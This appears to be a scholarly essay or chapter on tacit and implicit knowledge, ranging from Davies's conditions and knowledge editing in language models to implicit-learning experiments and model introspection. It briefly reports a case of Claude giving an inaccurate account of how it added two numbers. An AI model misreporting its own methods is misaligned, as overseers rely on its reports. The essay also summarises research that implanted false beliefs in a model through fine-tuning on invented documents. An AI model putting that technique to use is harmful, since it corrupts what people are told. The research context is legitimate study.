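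Wright's objection is serious for anyone who hopes to show that speakers literally know such principles. It is less serious if tacit knowledge only means that a system's behaviour is caused by an internal structure corresponding to a rule that nobody has stated in the system. Tacit knowledge in this sense is more than conformity to a rule, but it need not be the kind of knowledge Silva and Littlejohn disagree about.

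### Davies's three conditions

The philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's idea and applied it to neural networks in 1990. Budding explains Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with either "Paris" or "Berlin". The network always answers correctly, so it at least conforms to the facts about where the landmarks are. To have tacit knowledge of those facts, it must also meet three conditions.

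1. *Semantic description.* Its inputs and outputs must represent something. Here they are about landmarks and cities.
2. *Causal systematicity.* When several answers follow the same pattern of meaning, one internal component must help to cause all of them. One component should contribute to every answer about the Eiffel Tower, and another to every answer about the Brandenburg Gate.
3. *Syntactic structure.* Inputs with the same meaning must share a feature that brings the right component into play, such as a unit that is active whenever a sentence is about the Eiffel Tower. (Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.)

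A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail the condition of causal systematicity. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher can change the component that produces the answer to one sentence about the Eiffel Tower so that it gives "Berlin", and then check whether the answers to the other sentences change too.

| Sentence to complete | Either network before the change | Shared cause, after the change | Memorised pairs, after the change |
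|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in … | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, go to … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Eiffel Tower is the main sight of … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré-Cœur is in … | Paris | Paris | Paris |

This is a deliberate version of the injury Evans imagined. The last row matters as much as the others, because a change that moved every landmark to Berlin would not show that the network has a component for the Eiffel Tower in particular.

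### Why Davies thought networks would fail

Davies denied that ordinary neural networks could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they lacked syntactic structure. A traditional computer program uses the same symbol for coffee every time. A network with distributed representation uses a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee share no common element, nothing ensures that the same component will process them all.

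Budding replies that language models meet a weaker version of the condition. Their first layer, the embedding layer, turns each word into a long list of numbers called a vector, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. She argues that inputs with the same meaning need only lie close together for the network to process them in the same way.

Budding may be conceding too much to Davies. In many language models, a word starts out with the same vector wherever it occurs, and context changes it only in later layers. Two sentences that name the Eiffel Tower therefore share the vectors for its name at the input. She needs the weaker condition mainly for sentences that refer to the tower in other words, such as "the iron landmark on the Champ de Mars". But closeness can't be enough. "Eiffel Tower" and "Brandenburg Gate" both name landmarks in European capitals, so their vectors are probably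 fairly close too, and the model still has to associate them with different cities. Budding's case therefore depends mostly on evidence that models have common causes of the right kind.

### Editing a fact in a language model

Her evidence comes from experiments on two early language models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where the models store facts. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. They then corrupted that activity until the model no longer answered "Seattle", and restored the original activity one place at a time to see where this brought the right answer back. The most important places were in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject ("Needle").

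Meng and colleagues then tried to overwrite a fact there. They treated the layer as a memory in which one vector, the key, retrieves another, the value. Let *W* be the layer's weights, *k* the vector that arrives for "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower", and *m* a vector that would make the model say "Rome". The simplest edit that does the job is

new *W* = *W* + (*m* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k*)

After this change, *k* retrieves *m*. Any other key *q* now retrieves its old value plus (*m* − *Wk*) multiplied by (*k*·*q*)/(*k*·*k*). This extra term is zero if *q* is perpendicular to *k*, and it grows as *q* becomes more similar to *k*. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, refines this update to account for how the layer's usual keys overlap.

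The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and left answers about other subjects unchanged. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin describes passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts many weights by further training, taught GPT-J the new facts every time, but the model then answered nearly 90 per cent of the prompts about neighbouring subjects incorrectly.

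Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence that the models are causally systematic. She also mentions a 2023 finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that edits at other layers worked about as well as edits at the places Meng and colleagues had identified. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact at that place. An edit can also create a common cause where there was none. If someone adds one new component that overrides many memorised answers, all the paraphrases will change together, even though the original answers had separate causes. The table above assumes that the researcher changes a component the network already uses, and a successful edit doesn't guarantee this.

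### How far an edit spreads

A person who learns a new fact usually revises other beliefs too. Similarly, a model that learns that Trump has replaced Biden as president should change its answer about the first lady but not about the capital. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives this example and aims to make edits change related answers without affecting unrelated ones.

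Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits and found that the leading methods for editing a fact in a model often failed to change other facts that follow from it. Telling the model the new fact in its prompt worked better. Later methods still had trouble. *SUIT* (2025) includes results for 100 edits about well-known subjects made with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME. The edited model was always right when a question used another name for the subject. But it was right only 21 per cent of the time about logical consequences of the edit, 48 per cent on one kind of two-step question, and never on the other kind.

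These failures don't refute Budding. Davies asks for a common cause behind different ways of stating *one* fact, so he would expect an edit to work under every name for the subject. The failures do suggest that the edited facts are not beliefs by Stich's standard. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still recommends the Paris metro to get there has something like Anna's stored grammar, which affects many sentences but doesn't combine with her beliefs.

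Other results are harder for Budding to accommodate. If a component represents a fact, changing it should affect sentences according to what they mean. But *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that an edit tends to spread to another fact when the model stores the two in similar weights, even if they are logically unrelated or contradict each other. The edit may also fail to appear when someone asks about the same fact in another language. The editing formula makes this less surprising, since its extra term depends on how similar two vectors are, and facts with similar vectors needn't imply each other.

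Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used the word "not" to expose the problem. In one example, they edited models to say that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, was English. The models then completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", with high confidence. Even when the edit itself used the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the models tended to complete both sentences with "English". All nine editing methods failed on negated questions in all four datasets.

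Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits link a name to a word without changing what the model represents about the person. They are probably right, but the edits are weaker evidence about facts that models learn in ordinary training, because an edit only has to make one word more likely, whereas a model in training has to predict many sentences in which the same fact matters in different ways. Budding's question is about facts learned in training, and editing may be too crude to show how a model holds them.

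Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared editing with something closer to ordinary learning. They tried to make Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, accept false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. One method was AlphaEdit, and another was fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true. They then gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run.

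The models trained on documents usually relied on the false claim in such tasks, and the edited models mostly did not. The document-trained models also tended to stick to the claim when another model argued against them, and even when the researchers told them they had been trained on a falsehood. By Stich's test of inferential integration, these claims behave much more like beliefs than like stored grammar. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but rejected it when asked to find errors in a text. So whether a model believes a claim may have no yes-or-no answer, because the model can rely on the claim in one kind of task and not in another.

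### Adding on a circle

Facts about landmarks are hard to trace inside a model with billions of weights. Davies's conditions are much easier to apply to a small network that researchers understand almost completely. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. The ordinary sum of 68 and 57 is 125, which is 12 past a full turn, so the answer is 12. The network saw only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs in training, but it eventually answered practically all the others correctly too.

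When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, they found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle. If the whole circle represents 113, each step is 360/113, or about 3.186 degrees:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 216.64° | −0.8024 | −0.5967 |
| 57 | 181.59° | −0.9996 | −0.0278 |
| 12 | 38.23° | 0.7855 | 0.6188 |

Adding the first two angles gives 398.23 degrees, which is a full turn plus 38.23, the angle for 12. The network has no direct way to add angles, but it can get the same result from their sines and cosines with two identities that students learn in trigonometry:

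cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*
sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

If *A* is the angle for 68 and *B* is the angle for 57, the first identity gives 0.8021 − 0.0166 = 0.7855, the cosine of the angle for 12. The second gives 0.5965 + 0.0223 = 0.6188, the sine of that angle. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. For the right answer the difference is 0°, so it gets the highest possible score, cos 0° = 1.

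One circle isn't enough in practice, because 12 would score 1 and 13 would score cos 3.186°, or 0.998, so the network could easily output 13 instead. The network therefore used five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. On the first of these, 12 and 13 are about 45 degrees apart, and on the last about 166 degrees. If the five scores are added with equal weight, 12 totals 5 and 13 totals about −1.97.

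Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's activity. When they removed the part that belongs to these five circles, the network failed at the task, and when they kept only that part, it still did the task well. The network therefore passes the kind of test Davies's conditions call for, since the same components help to produce every sum. Each number also enters as the same vector every time, so the network has syntactic structure in Davies's original sense and doesn't need Budding's weaker version. The network arranged its inputs around circles in numerical order, which is a good reason to describe them as numbers even though it receives them only as 113 arbitrary symbols.

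The network also went through both conditions that Budding's imaginary networks illustrate. Early in training, it had memorised the training pairs, so it answered those correctly and failed on the rest. It got the rest right only after thousands more passes through the training pairs. Its answers to the training pairs had not changed, but by then they had a common cause.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks trained on modular addition use a different method. These networks average the positions of the two numbers on the circle and work out the answer from the midpoint. The networks are rather like Quine's schoolboys, since two procedures fit all the answers and each network uses one of them. Researchers can tell which procedure a network uses even though it can't state anything, whereas Quine thought a rule could guide a speaker only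 if the speaker could state it.

Still, neither network believes the identities it uses. Like Evans's rat, each network does only one thing. It can't apply the identities to a problem about triangles or use them to correct someone's homework, and it has no beliefs for them to combine with.

### Adding by many narrow rules

Large language models sometimes add less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how several models, including GPT-J and one of the Pythia models, answer short arithmetic questions. They found many units that each respond to a narrow pattern and make matching answers more likely. Some respond when one of the numbers in the question falls within a certain range. Others respond when the result falls within a certain range or leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number.

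Suppose one unit favours answers between 120 and 130, and another favours answers that end in 5. If both respond to 68 + 57, only 125 gets support from both. No step in this process corresponds to a general rule of addition. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it explains most of the models' accuracy. It isn't memorisation, because each unit helps with many sums, including some that may not have been in the training data. Claude also combined a rough size with a last digit when it added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, though it wrongly said it had carried the one. Its last-digit calculation covers more cases than a single narrow unit would.

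By Davies's standard, the modular network has tacit knowledge of addition modulo 113, but a model that adds with a bag of heuristics lacks tacit knowledge of addition. That model can still have tacit knowledge of many narrow rules, because causal systematicity is relative to a pattern. For example, a unit that contributes to every sum ending in 5 is a common cause for those sums. Damage to one heuristic should therefore cause errors only in the sums it covers, while damage to the modular network's circles affects sums of every kind.

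Later work makes the contrast less sharp. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) examined three language models, again including GPT-J, and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that encodes both a number's size and its position on several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so a number's position on it corresponds to its last digit. The models add largely by rotating one number's position by the other's, much as the small network does. Both findings could be true of the same model. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 might be responding to a position on the circle of 10, in which case what looks like a separate heuristic would share a cause with many others. The helix doesn't account for everything these models do when they add, so they probably meet Davies's condition for addition only in part.

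## What people learn before they can say it

Nanda and colleagues could work out how their network adds because they could inspect every weight. Psychologists can't do that with Anna, and because nobody has a complete list of the rules of English, they also can't be sure what she has learned. In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided the second problem by testing people on an invented grammar. He knew all its rules, and his participants had never come across any of them.

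### Reber's letter strings

A grammar of this kind is like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter. Anyone who walks from the entrance to an exit and writes down the letters along the way produces a grammatical string. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, print such a map with some of its strings, including MVT, MTTV and MTTTVT. All three fit a route that consists of an M, zero or more Ts, a V and an optional final T. That route could also produce MTV, but not MVV. Strings such as VXVRXR take other routes.

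In Reber's 1967 experiment, one group memorised strings that followed a set of grammatical rules, and another memorised random ones. The first group then judged whether each of 44 new strings followed the rules. They got 79 per cent right, well above chance, but couldn't say what the rules were.

Reber concluded that people have an unconscious mechanism for extracting abstract rules from examples, and called the process implicit learning. If he was right, implicit learning could explain how Anna learned English grammar without being able to state it. But his conclusion combines the claim that participants learned rules with the claim that they were unaware of what they had learned. Shanks and St. John argue that we should test these claims separately, because people can learn rules consciously and might learn things other than rules unconsciously.

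### What a test of awareness must do

Shanks and St. John propose two criteria for showing that learning was unconscious.

Under the information criterion, researchers must ask participants about the information that actually improved their performance. Participants may have learned something simpler than the rule the experimenter had in mind. If so, they won't be able to describe the rule, even if they are fully aware of what they did learn.

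The sensitivity criterion requires a test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does. Open questions usually fail this requirement, because people often recognise things that they couldn't recall when asked. So a person's failure to mention something in an interview is only weak evidence that they don't know it.

Both problems affect an experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues. Participants pressed a key to show which quarter of a screen contained the digit 6. The trials came in runs of seven, and the digit's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its position on trial 7. Over 4,608 runs, people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the researchers changed the rules. None of the participants could say which earlier trials predicted the seventh.

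Lewicki and colleagues counted participants as aware only if they could give a complete set of four positions and the position that followed. But after the digit appeared in one particular quarter on trial 6, it was twice as likely to appear in two of the quarters on trial 7 as in the other two. Someone who had noticed only this pattern could respond faster and still count as unaware. The interview also lacked the screen, keys and rhythm of the task, all of which might have reminded people of what they knew.

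The criteria are strict, but an experiment can meet them. Lovibond showed people two pictures and gave them an electric shock after one of the pictures. They continually moved a pointer to show how much they expected a shock, while he measured the electrical response of their skin. Only people who were aware of the connection reacted more strongly to the picture that preceded the shock. The same reaction in people who reported no difference in expectation would have been good evidence of unconscious learning.

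### Rules or fragments

Participants in grammar experiments seem to learn mostly which letters appear next to each other. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, gave one group whole strings to study and another group only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The two groups later judged new strings equally well.

Perruchet and Pacteau then tested people on two kinds of ungrammatical string. Some contained letter pairs that the grammar never allows, and others contained only permitted pairs but in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 means random answers, participants scored 22 for the first kind and 7 for the second. In a third experiment, people rated how familiar individual pairs were. They rated only 3 of 25 old pairs as less familiar than any new pair, and this conscious knowledge was enough to account for their judgments of whole strings.

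Participants also mention fragments when researchers ask for their reasons. In a study by Reber and Allen, they justified 821 of 2,000 judgments, most often by pointing to a pair of letters, especially the first pair in the string. But their explanations may leave something out. Mathews and colleagues asked people to stop at intervals and tell an imaginary partner how to recognise a good string. Other people who were given these instructions did worse on the test than those who had trained on the strings. Shanks and St. John reply that this was another open-ended question, so it probably missed knowledge that people could have recognised.

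In a more sensitive test, Zoltan Dienes and colleagues showed participants the start of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. This test detected more knowledge than the grammar judgments did. Reber's side objected that unconscious knowledge might also guide these choices, since a person could pick M just because it feels right. Shanks and St. John answer that if we reject the test for this reason, we have to rely on interviews, and then nobody could show that the test of awareness was sensitive enough.

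That is a fair complaint about the evidence, but the lack of a better test doesn't show that the participants' knowledge was conscious. Shanks and St. John assume that only conscious knowledge affects the continuation test, and they admit that this may be wrong. A person who picks M by feel is aware that M seems right, but may be unaware that she has seen M follow T many times.

The best evidence that people learn something more abstract than letter pairs comes from experiments that change the symbols. Altmann and colleagues had participants study letter strings and then judge sequences of musical tones, some of which followed the same grammar with a tone in place of each letter. Studying the letters improved their judgments by about 5 per cent. Memory for letter pairs can't explain this, because the tones contained no letters. Shanks and St. John suggest that people had noticed something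 simple, such as that the first two symbols are never the same, and could have said so if asked. This is plausible because the gain was small, but researchers would have to ask the participants to find out.

So 79 per cent accuracy doesn't show that people unconsciously know the grammar. They may instead have many narrow pieces of knowledge that together give mostly correct answers, like the language models that add using a bag of heuristics. We can't safely conclude the same about Anna, because she couldn't learn verb agreement from pairs of neighbouring words. In "The box of small red bricks is heavy", the verb agrees with "box", five words earlier, and not with "bricks" next to it.

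### Small samples and missing awareness

Implicit learning is also hard to establish because its definition requires an absence of awareness. P. J. Reber (2013), a different Reber from the one who did the letter-string studies, attributes much of the controversy to the impossibility of proving a negative. One alternative is to define kinds of memory by the brain systems responsible for them, such as the one that surgeons damaged in H.M. This is precise, but it doesn't directly explain how the kinds of memory work differently.

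Researchers can easily miss awareness, especially in a small study. The clearest demonstration concerns contextual cuing, a type of visual search experiment in which people look for a T among many Ls on hundreds of displays, some of which recur. They gradually become faster on the repeated displays. Afterwards, the researchers typically show them old and new displays and ask which they have seen before. If the answers aren't significantly better than chance, the researchers conclude that the learning was unconscious.

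*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 such studies containing 181 tests of awareness. The result was significant in 21.5 per cent of the tests, but only about 5 per cent should have been significant by chance if nobody had been aware of anything. The non-significant results in the other 78.5 per cent are therefore weaker evidence for unconscious learning than they seem.

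The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations in the direction of awareness, among the studies that gave enough detail to calculate it. The median sample was 16 people. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.31 only about 21 per cent of the time, almost exactly how often the studies found an effect. Researchers would need 84 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with the usual test.

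A simple example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a participant sees 12 old displays and 12 new ones, remembers two of the old ones and guesses about the rest. On average, she will say "old" to seven of the old displays (the two she remembers and five of the other ten) and to six of the new ones. Remembering two displays therefore produces a difference of one answer out of 24.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by excluding everyone who scores above chance on the awareness test and checking whether the others still learned. Vadillo and colleagues show with a simulation why this doesn't work. They gave each imaginary participant a single memory strength *s*, which averaged 1, and used it to calculate both results:

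speed-up in milliseconds = 100*s* + 30*e*₁
awareness score = 0.3*s* + *e*₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are separate random errors. The simulation has no unconscious memory, because *s* produces both results. Yet participants whose awareness score was zero or lower still sped up by about 70 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the whole group. Many of them scored that low because of random error on the awareness test.

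A more recent experiment, *Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing*, shows the same pattern in real data. When the researchers excluded the 10 participants who had scored above chance, the learning effect shrank but didn't disappear. They reasonably conclude that they can't rule out that explicit awareness contributed.

Defenders of unconscious learning can't directly compare the large gain in speed with recognition that is barely above chance. Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023) explain why in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*. Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than newborn girls on average, and anyone who weighs hundreds of babies will find the difference. But individual weights vary by about 400 grams, so someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55 per cent of the time. The same weights show a clear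 average difference but allow only poor guesses about individual babies.

Meyen and colleagues therefore calculated how well someone could tell repeated displays from new ones by looking only at participants' search times and calling the faster half repeated. They compared this with how well the participants themselves recognised the displays. In a reanalysis of 20 studies, they found little or no evidence that the search times contained more information than the participants' recognition judgements. *Unconscious or underpowered?* also found signs of awareness when it pooled studies of probabilistic cuing, a related search task, though the individual studies were much too small to detect them.

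Vadillo and colleagues go too far when they say their result shows that the learning was conscious. It shows that some participants recognised some displays, but not that recognising them made anyone faster. In their further analysis, most of the individual tests favoured the absence of awareness, though never strongly. Unconscious learning is therefore unproven in these experiments, and the grammar experiments would need a similar analysis.

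### Piaget on success and understanding

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied children who were aware of what they were trying to do and whether they had done it. He wanted to know when they became aware of *how* they did it. In one study from his book *The Grasp of Consciousness*, children whirled a ball on a string and let go so that it would land in a box. A ball released from a circle flies off in the direction it was moving at that instant, so to hit a box straight ahead, a child has to let go when the ball is at her side. Young children learned to do this, but many said they let go when the ball was in front of them, facing the box.

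Piaget found something similar with crawling, which children master as babies. People usually crawl by moving a hand together with the opposite knee. When asked to crawl and then describe how they did it, young children often said they moved both hands and then both knees, or one side of the body and then the other.

Piaget thought that awareness starts with the goal and the result of an action, and only later reaches the means. This explains why the children couldn't describe what they did, but not why they described something else. His explanation for the ball is that they reported what they thought *must* have happened. If a ball ends up in the box, it seems obvious that it set out from a point facing the box. When Claude said it carried the one, it also described a sensible method that it hadn't used.

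Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion also applies here, because a child who gives the wrong description might still pick out the right moment if she watched the throw in slow motion. But insensitive questions explain missing answers better than they explain confident wrong ones.

### The blocks that wouldn't balance

The children Piaget studied had wrong ideas about their actions but still succeeded. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder, who worked in the same Genevan tradition, found that a wrong idea can also get in the way. In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, they gave children blocks to balance on a narrow rail. Some blocks were evenly weighted, some had an obvious weight at one end, and some had a weight hidden inside.

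Children of about four or five usually managed to balance the blocks on the rail. They treated each block as a new problem and pushed it back and forth until it felt steady. Children of about six put every block on the rail at its middle. This worked for the evenly weighted blocks, but the unevenly weighted ones fell off. The children tried the middle again, more carefully, instead of moving these blocks, and then said they couldn't be balanced. By about eight, children started near the middle and moved the block to allow for uneven weight.

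It takes only a little arithmetic to see how wrong the middle can be. Take an even block 30 centimetres long that weighs 100 grams, and glue a 50-gram weight to its right-hand end. The weight is 15 centimetres from the middle and makes up a third of the total of 150 grams, so the balance point is

(50 × 15) / 150 = 5 centimetres

to the right of the middle. A four-year-old can find that point by feel. A six-year-old who is sure that things balance in the middle won't look for it.

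The six-year-olds had made progress in one way, because they had noticed something that most blocks have in common. The four-year-olds learned nothing from one block that would help with the next. Having a theory also allowed the six-year-olds to see a block that fell off as an exception, rather than as just another block. Enough exceptions may eventually make a child think about weight, and she can then judge where a block with a visible weight will balance before she touches it.

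A theory can therefore make performance worse before making it better. This one did so because it was false for some of the blocks and the children trusted it more than what they felt with their hands. Socrates says in the *Meno* that people hold on to true opinions when they have reasons for them. The six-year-olds held on to a false opinion in the same way.

Success alone also can't show whether a child has a theory, since the youngest and oldest children both balanced the blocks. Mistakes are more informative, because a four-year-old's failures should be scattered, while a six-year-old fails on exactly the blocks that don't balance in the middle.

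### Redescribing a skill

Karmiloff-Smith built a general account of development on results like these. *Précis of Beyond modularity*, a summary of her 1992 book, presents it as a synthesis of Piaget, who thought children construct their own ways of thinking, and Fodor, who thought much of the mind's structure is innate. She proposed that children re-represent what they can already do in forms they can use more easily for other purposes, a process she called representational redescription.

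Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, summarises the stages and the ages at which they typically appear in several areas of skill.

1. *Level I, at three to four.* The child has a procedure that works, but can only run it.
2. *Level E1, at five.* The parts of the procedure become separate, so that other mental processes can use them. The child still can't talk about them.
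3. *Level E+, at six to seven.* The knowledge becomes conscious, and the child can report it.

For example, a child at level I who has a reliable way of drawing a person can only produce her usual man when asked to draw one who doesn't exist. Later she might leave out a leg, and later still she might swap an arm and a leg. To do either, she has to treat the leg as a separate part of a procedure she has been carrying out automatically. She can still use the old procedure to draw an ordinary man quickly.

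In Karmiloff-Smith's account, redescription begins once a skill is working well. A neural network learns very differently. Training changes its weights only as long as a change would reduce the loss, so once the network performs as well as it can, nothing in the procedure would cause it to represent its own method in another form.

In 1993, Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark used this contrast to argue that the neural networks of the time held knowledge that was in the system but not available to it. They thought such networks were good models of level I but that the later levels needed something more. Abrahamsen explains that a simple network doesn't store its knowledge separately from the process that uses it, and that it combines steps a person would do one at a time. The only way to get at the knowledge is to run the network. For example, Nanda and colleagues could find and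 describe the circles in the network that adds on a circle, but the network could only use them to add. Similarly, Pettit's pigeon can respond to triangles but can't think about triangularity.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith wanted a mind that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented" (quoted in Dennett, 1993, *Learning & Labeling*). They suggested keeping a trained network as it is and removing the least important units from a copy. The copy would be less accurate, but its simpler structure might be easier for other processes to use. They hadn't built such a system, and other processes might still be unable to read the smaller network.

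Abrahamsen doubts that children need new representations at all. In her version, a girl called Paloma already has the concept of a leg, which she used when she first learned to draw people. With practice, the drawing procedure became automatic and lost its connection to the concept. Later, she develops a general ability to match her concepts to the parts of her procedures, so she can find the leg and leave it out, even though the procedure itself has not been rewritten.

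This is simpler, but Abrahamsen sees a difficulty. A general ability should improve drawing, counting and everything else at about the same time, whereas Karmiloff-Smith held that each area develops separately. The changes come at similar ages in several areas, which gives Abrahamsen some support. Later work on drawing and block balancing has also cast doubt on the details of Karmiloff-Smith's theory. But both versions explain why a child can have a skill for years before she can break it into parts, and both hold that practice alone won't enable her to do so.

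Clark and Karmiloff-Smith made their claim about small networks that each did one job. A language model learns many tasks with the same weights, so what it learns from one task may be available for another without a separate stage of redescription. That would not establish whether the model can also report what it has learned.

### Explicit about what?

If knowledge becomes explicit in stages, "explicit" can't simply mean "conscious". In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) propose a definition based on how people use the word in conversation. Someone who calls Tom a bachelor conveys explicitly that he is a bachelor and implicitly that he is male. Similarly, a mind represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. A fact is implicit if no such state indicates it but it must be true for the explicit part to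 count as knowledge.

Knowing that an animal is a cat involves a content (that this is a cat), an attitude towards it (knowing, as opposed to wishing or pretending) and a holder (the person who knows). Dienes and Perner think people can represent more or less of this:

| What is explicit | What the person represents | What stays implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | This is a cat | That this is knowledge, and whose it is |
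| Content and attitude | Known fact: this is a cat | Whose knowledge it is |
| Content, attitude and holder | I know that this is a cat | None of the three |

In the first row, the person still knows that it is a cat. Although nothing labels the representation as knowledge, it is knowledge because her mind uses it as a description of the world, for instance when she decides whether to put the goldfish away.

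The content can also be more or less explicit. Suppose a screen flashes the word "butter" too briefly for people to notice. They then say "butter" more often than they otherwise would when asked to name a milk product, but they can't say which word they saw. Dienes and Perner suggest that people represent the property, roughly "butter", but not that any particular event had it, so they can't answer a question about the event. They do better if the experimenter tells them to guess, because then they can say whatever comes to mind.

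If people can pass a test by saying what comes to mind, then choosing a letter to follow VXT may not require them to know that they know anything. Reber's side in the dispute over his experiments was therefore right to question whether the continuation test measures only conscious knowledge. Two participants who don't know the grammar might both accept VXM, one believing she is guessing and the other saying she knows it is right because many strings began with VX. Both may represent the string as a good one, but only the second clearly represents this as something she knows.

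Dienes and Perner also hold that the parts become explicit in a fixed order, so nobody can represent herself as knowing something without representing what she knows. The tip-of-the-tongue state seems to be a counterexample, since a woman may be certain that she knows an actor's name and still be unable to produce it. They could reply that she explicitly represents that she knows *the actor's name*, which is a complete thought without the name in it. That is probably right, but it means that we have to specify the content before asking whether someone's knowledge of it is explicit. For example, Anna can know explicitly that "a red small box" is wrong, and know that she knows it, while nothing in her mind has the function of indicating the rule.

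## Whether language models can report what they have learned to do

Language models give clear, fluent answers when asked how they add two numbers or whether they give in when people argue with them. But their training text contains many descriptions of how people think and how AI behaves, so a model could produce such an answer without drawing on anything about itself. On Dienes and Perner's account, a model would explicitly know the rule it follows only if some internal state had the function of indicating that rule.

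A report shows that a model is aware of a pattern it has learned only if it meets three conditions. The report must be true. The state it describes must cause the report, so that a model in a different state would have given a different one. And the model must not be able to produce the report from general knowledge about AI systems or people alone. These conditions don't require the model to be conscious.

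A report can be true and still fail the condition about causes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, but may do so because its developers trained it to, without checking its own design. A report can also be true and have the right cause but tell us nothing an outsider couldn't have guessed. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to some of their own states. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) puts it, while everyone else has to go by what you do or tell them.

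### Reporting random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) looked for true reports that models couldn't produce from general knowledge. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, separately for each character. A negative weight means the character prefers less of the attribute.

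Suppose there are only three attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and Macbeth has these weights:

| | Floor area (−60) | Ceiling height (100) | Walkability (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condo A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −54 + 30 + 10 = −14 |
| Condo B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −12 + 50 + 10 = 48 |

Macbeth takes condo B. The models saw 50 choices like this for each character but never saw the weights.

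The researchers then gave the models new choices and worked out which weights the models were using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in those weights.

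Because the weights were random, the models couldn't reliably guess them from common sense. For example, most buyers like high ceilings, but the researchers were equally likely to make Macbeth prefer low ones, so a model couldn't rely on what it knew about buyers to report his preference. The models also couldn't work out their preferences by rereading their choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models the same questions before fine-tuning, and the answers had almost no relation to the weights the fine-tuned models used (0.10 and −0.01).

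Further training made the reports more accurate. The researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

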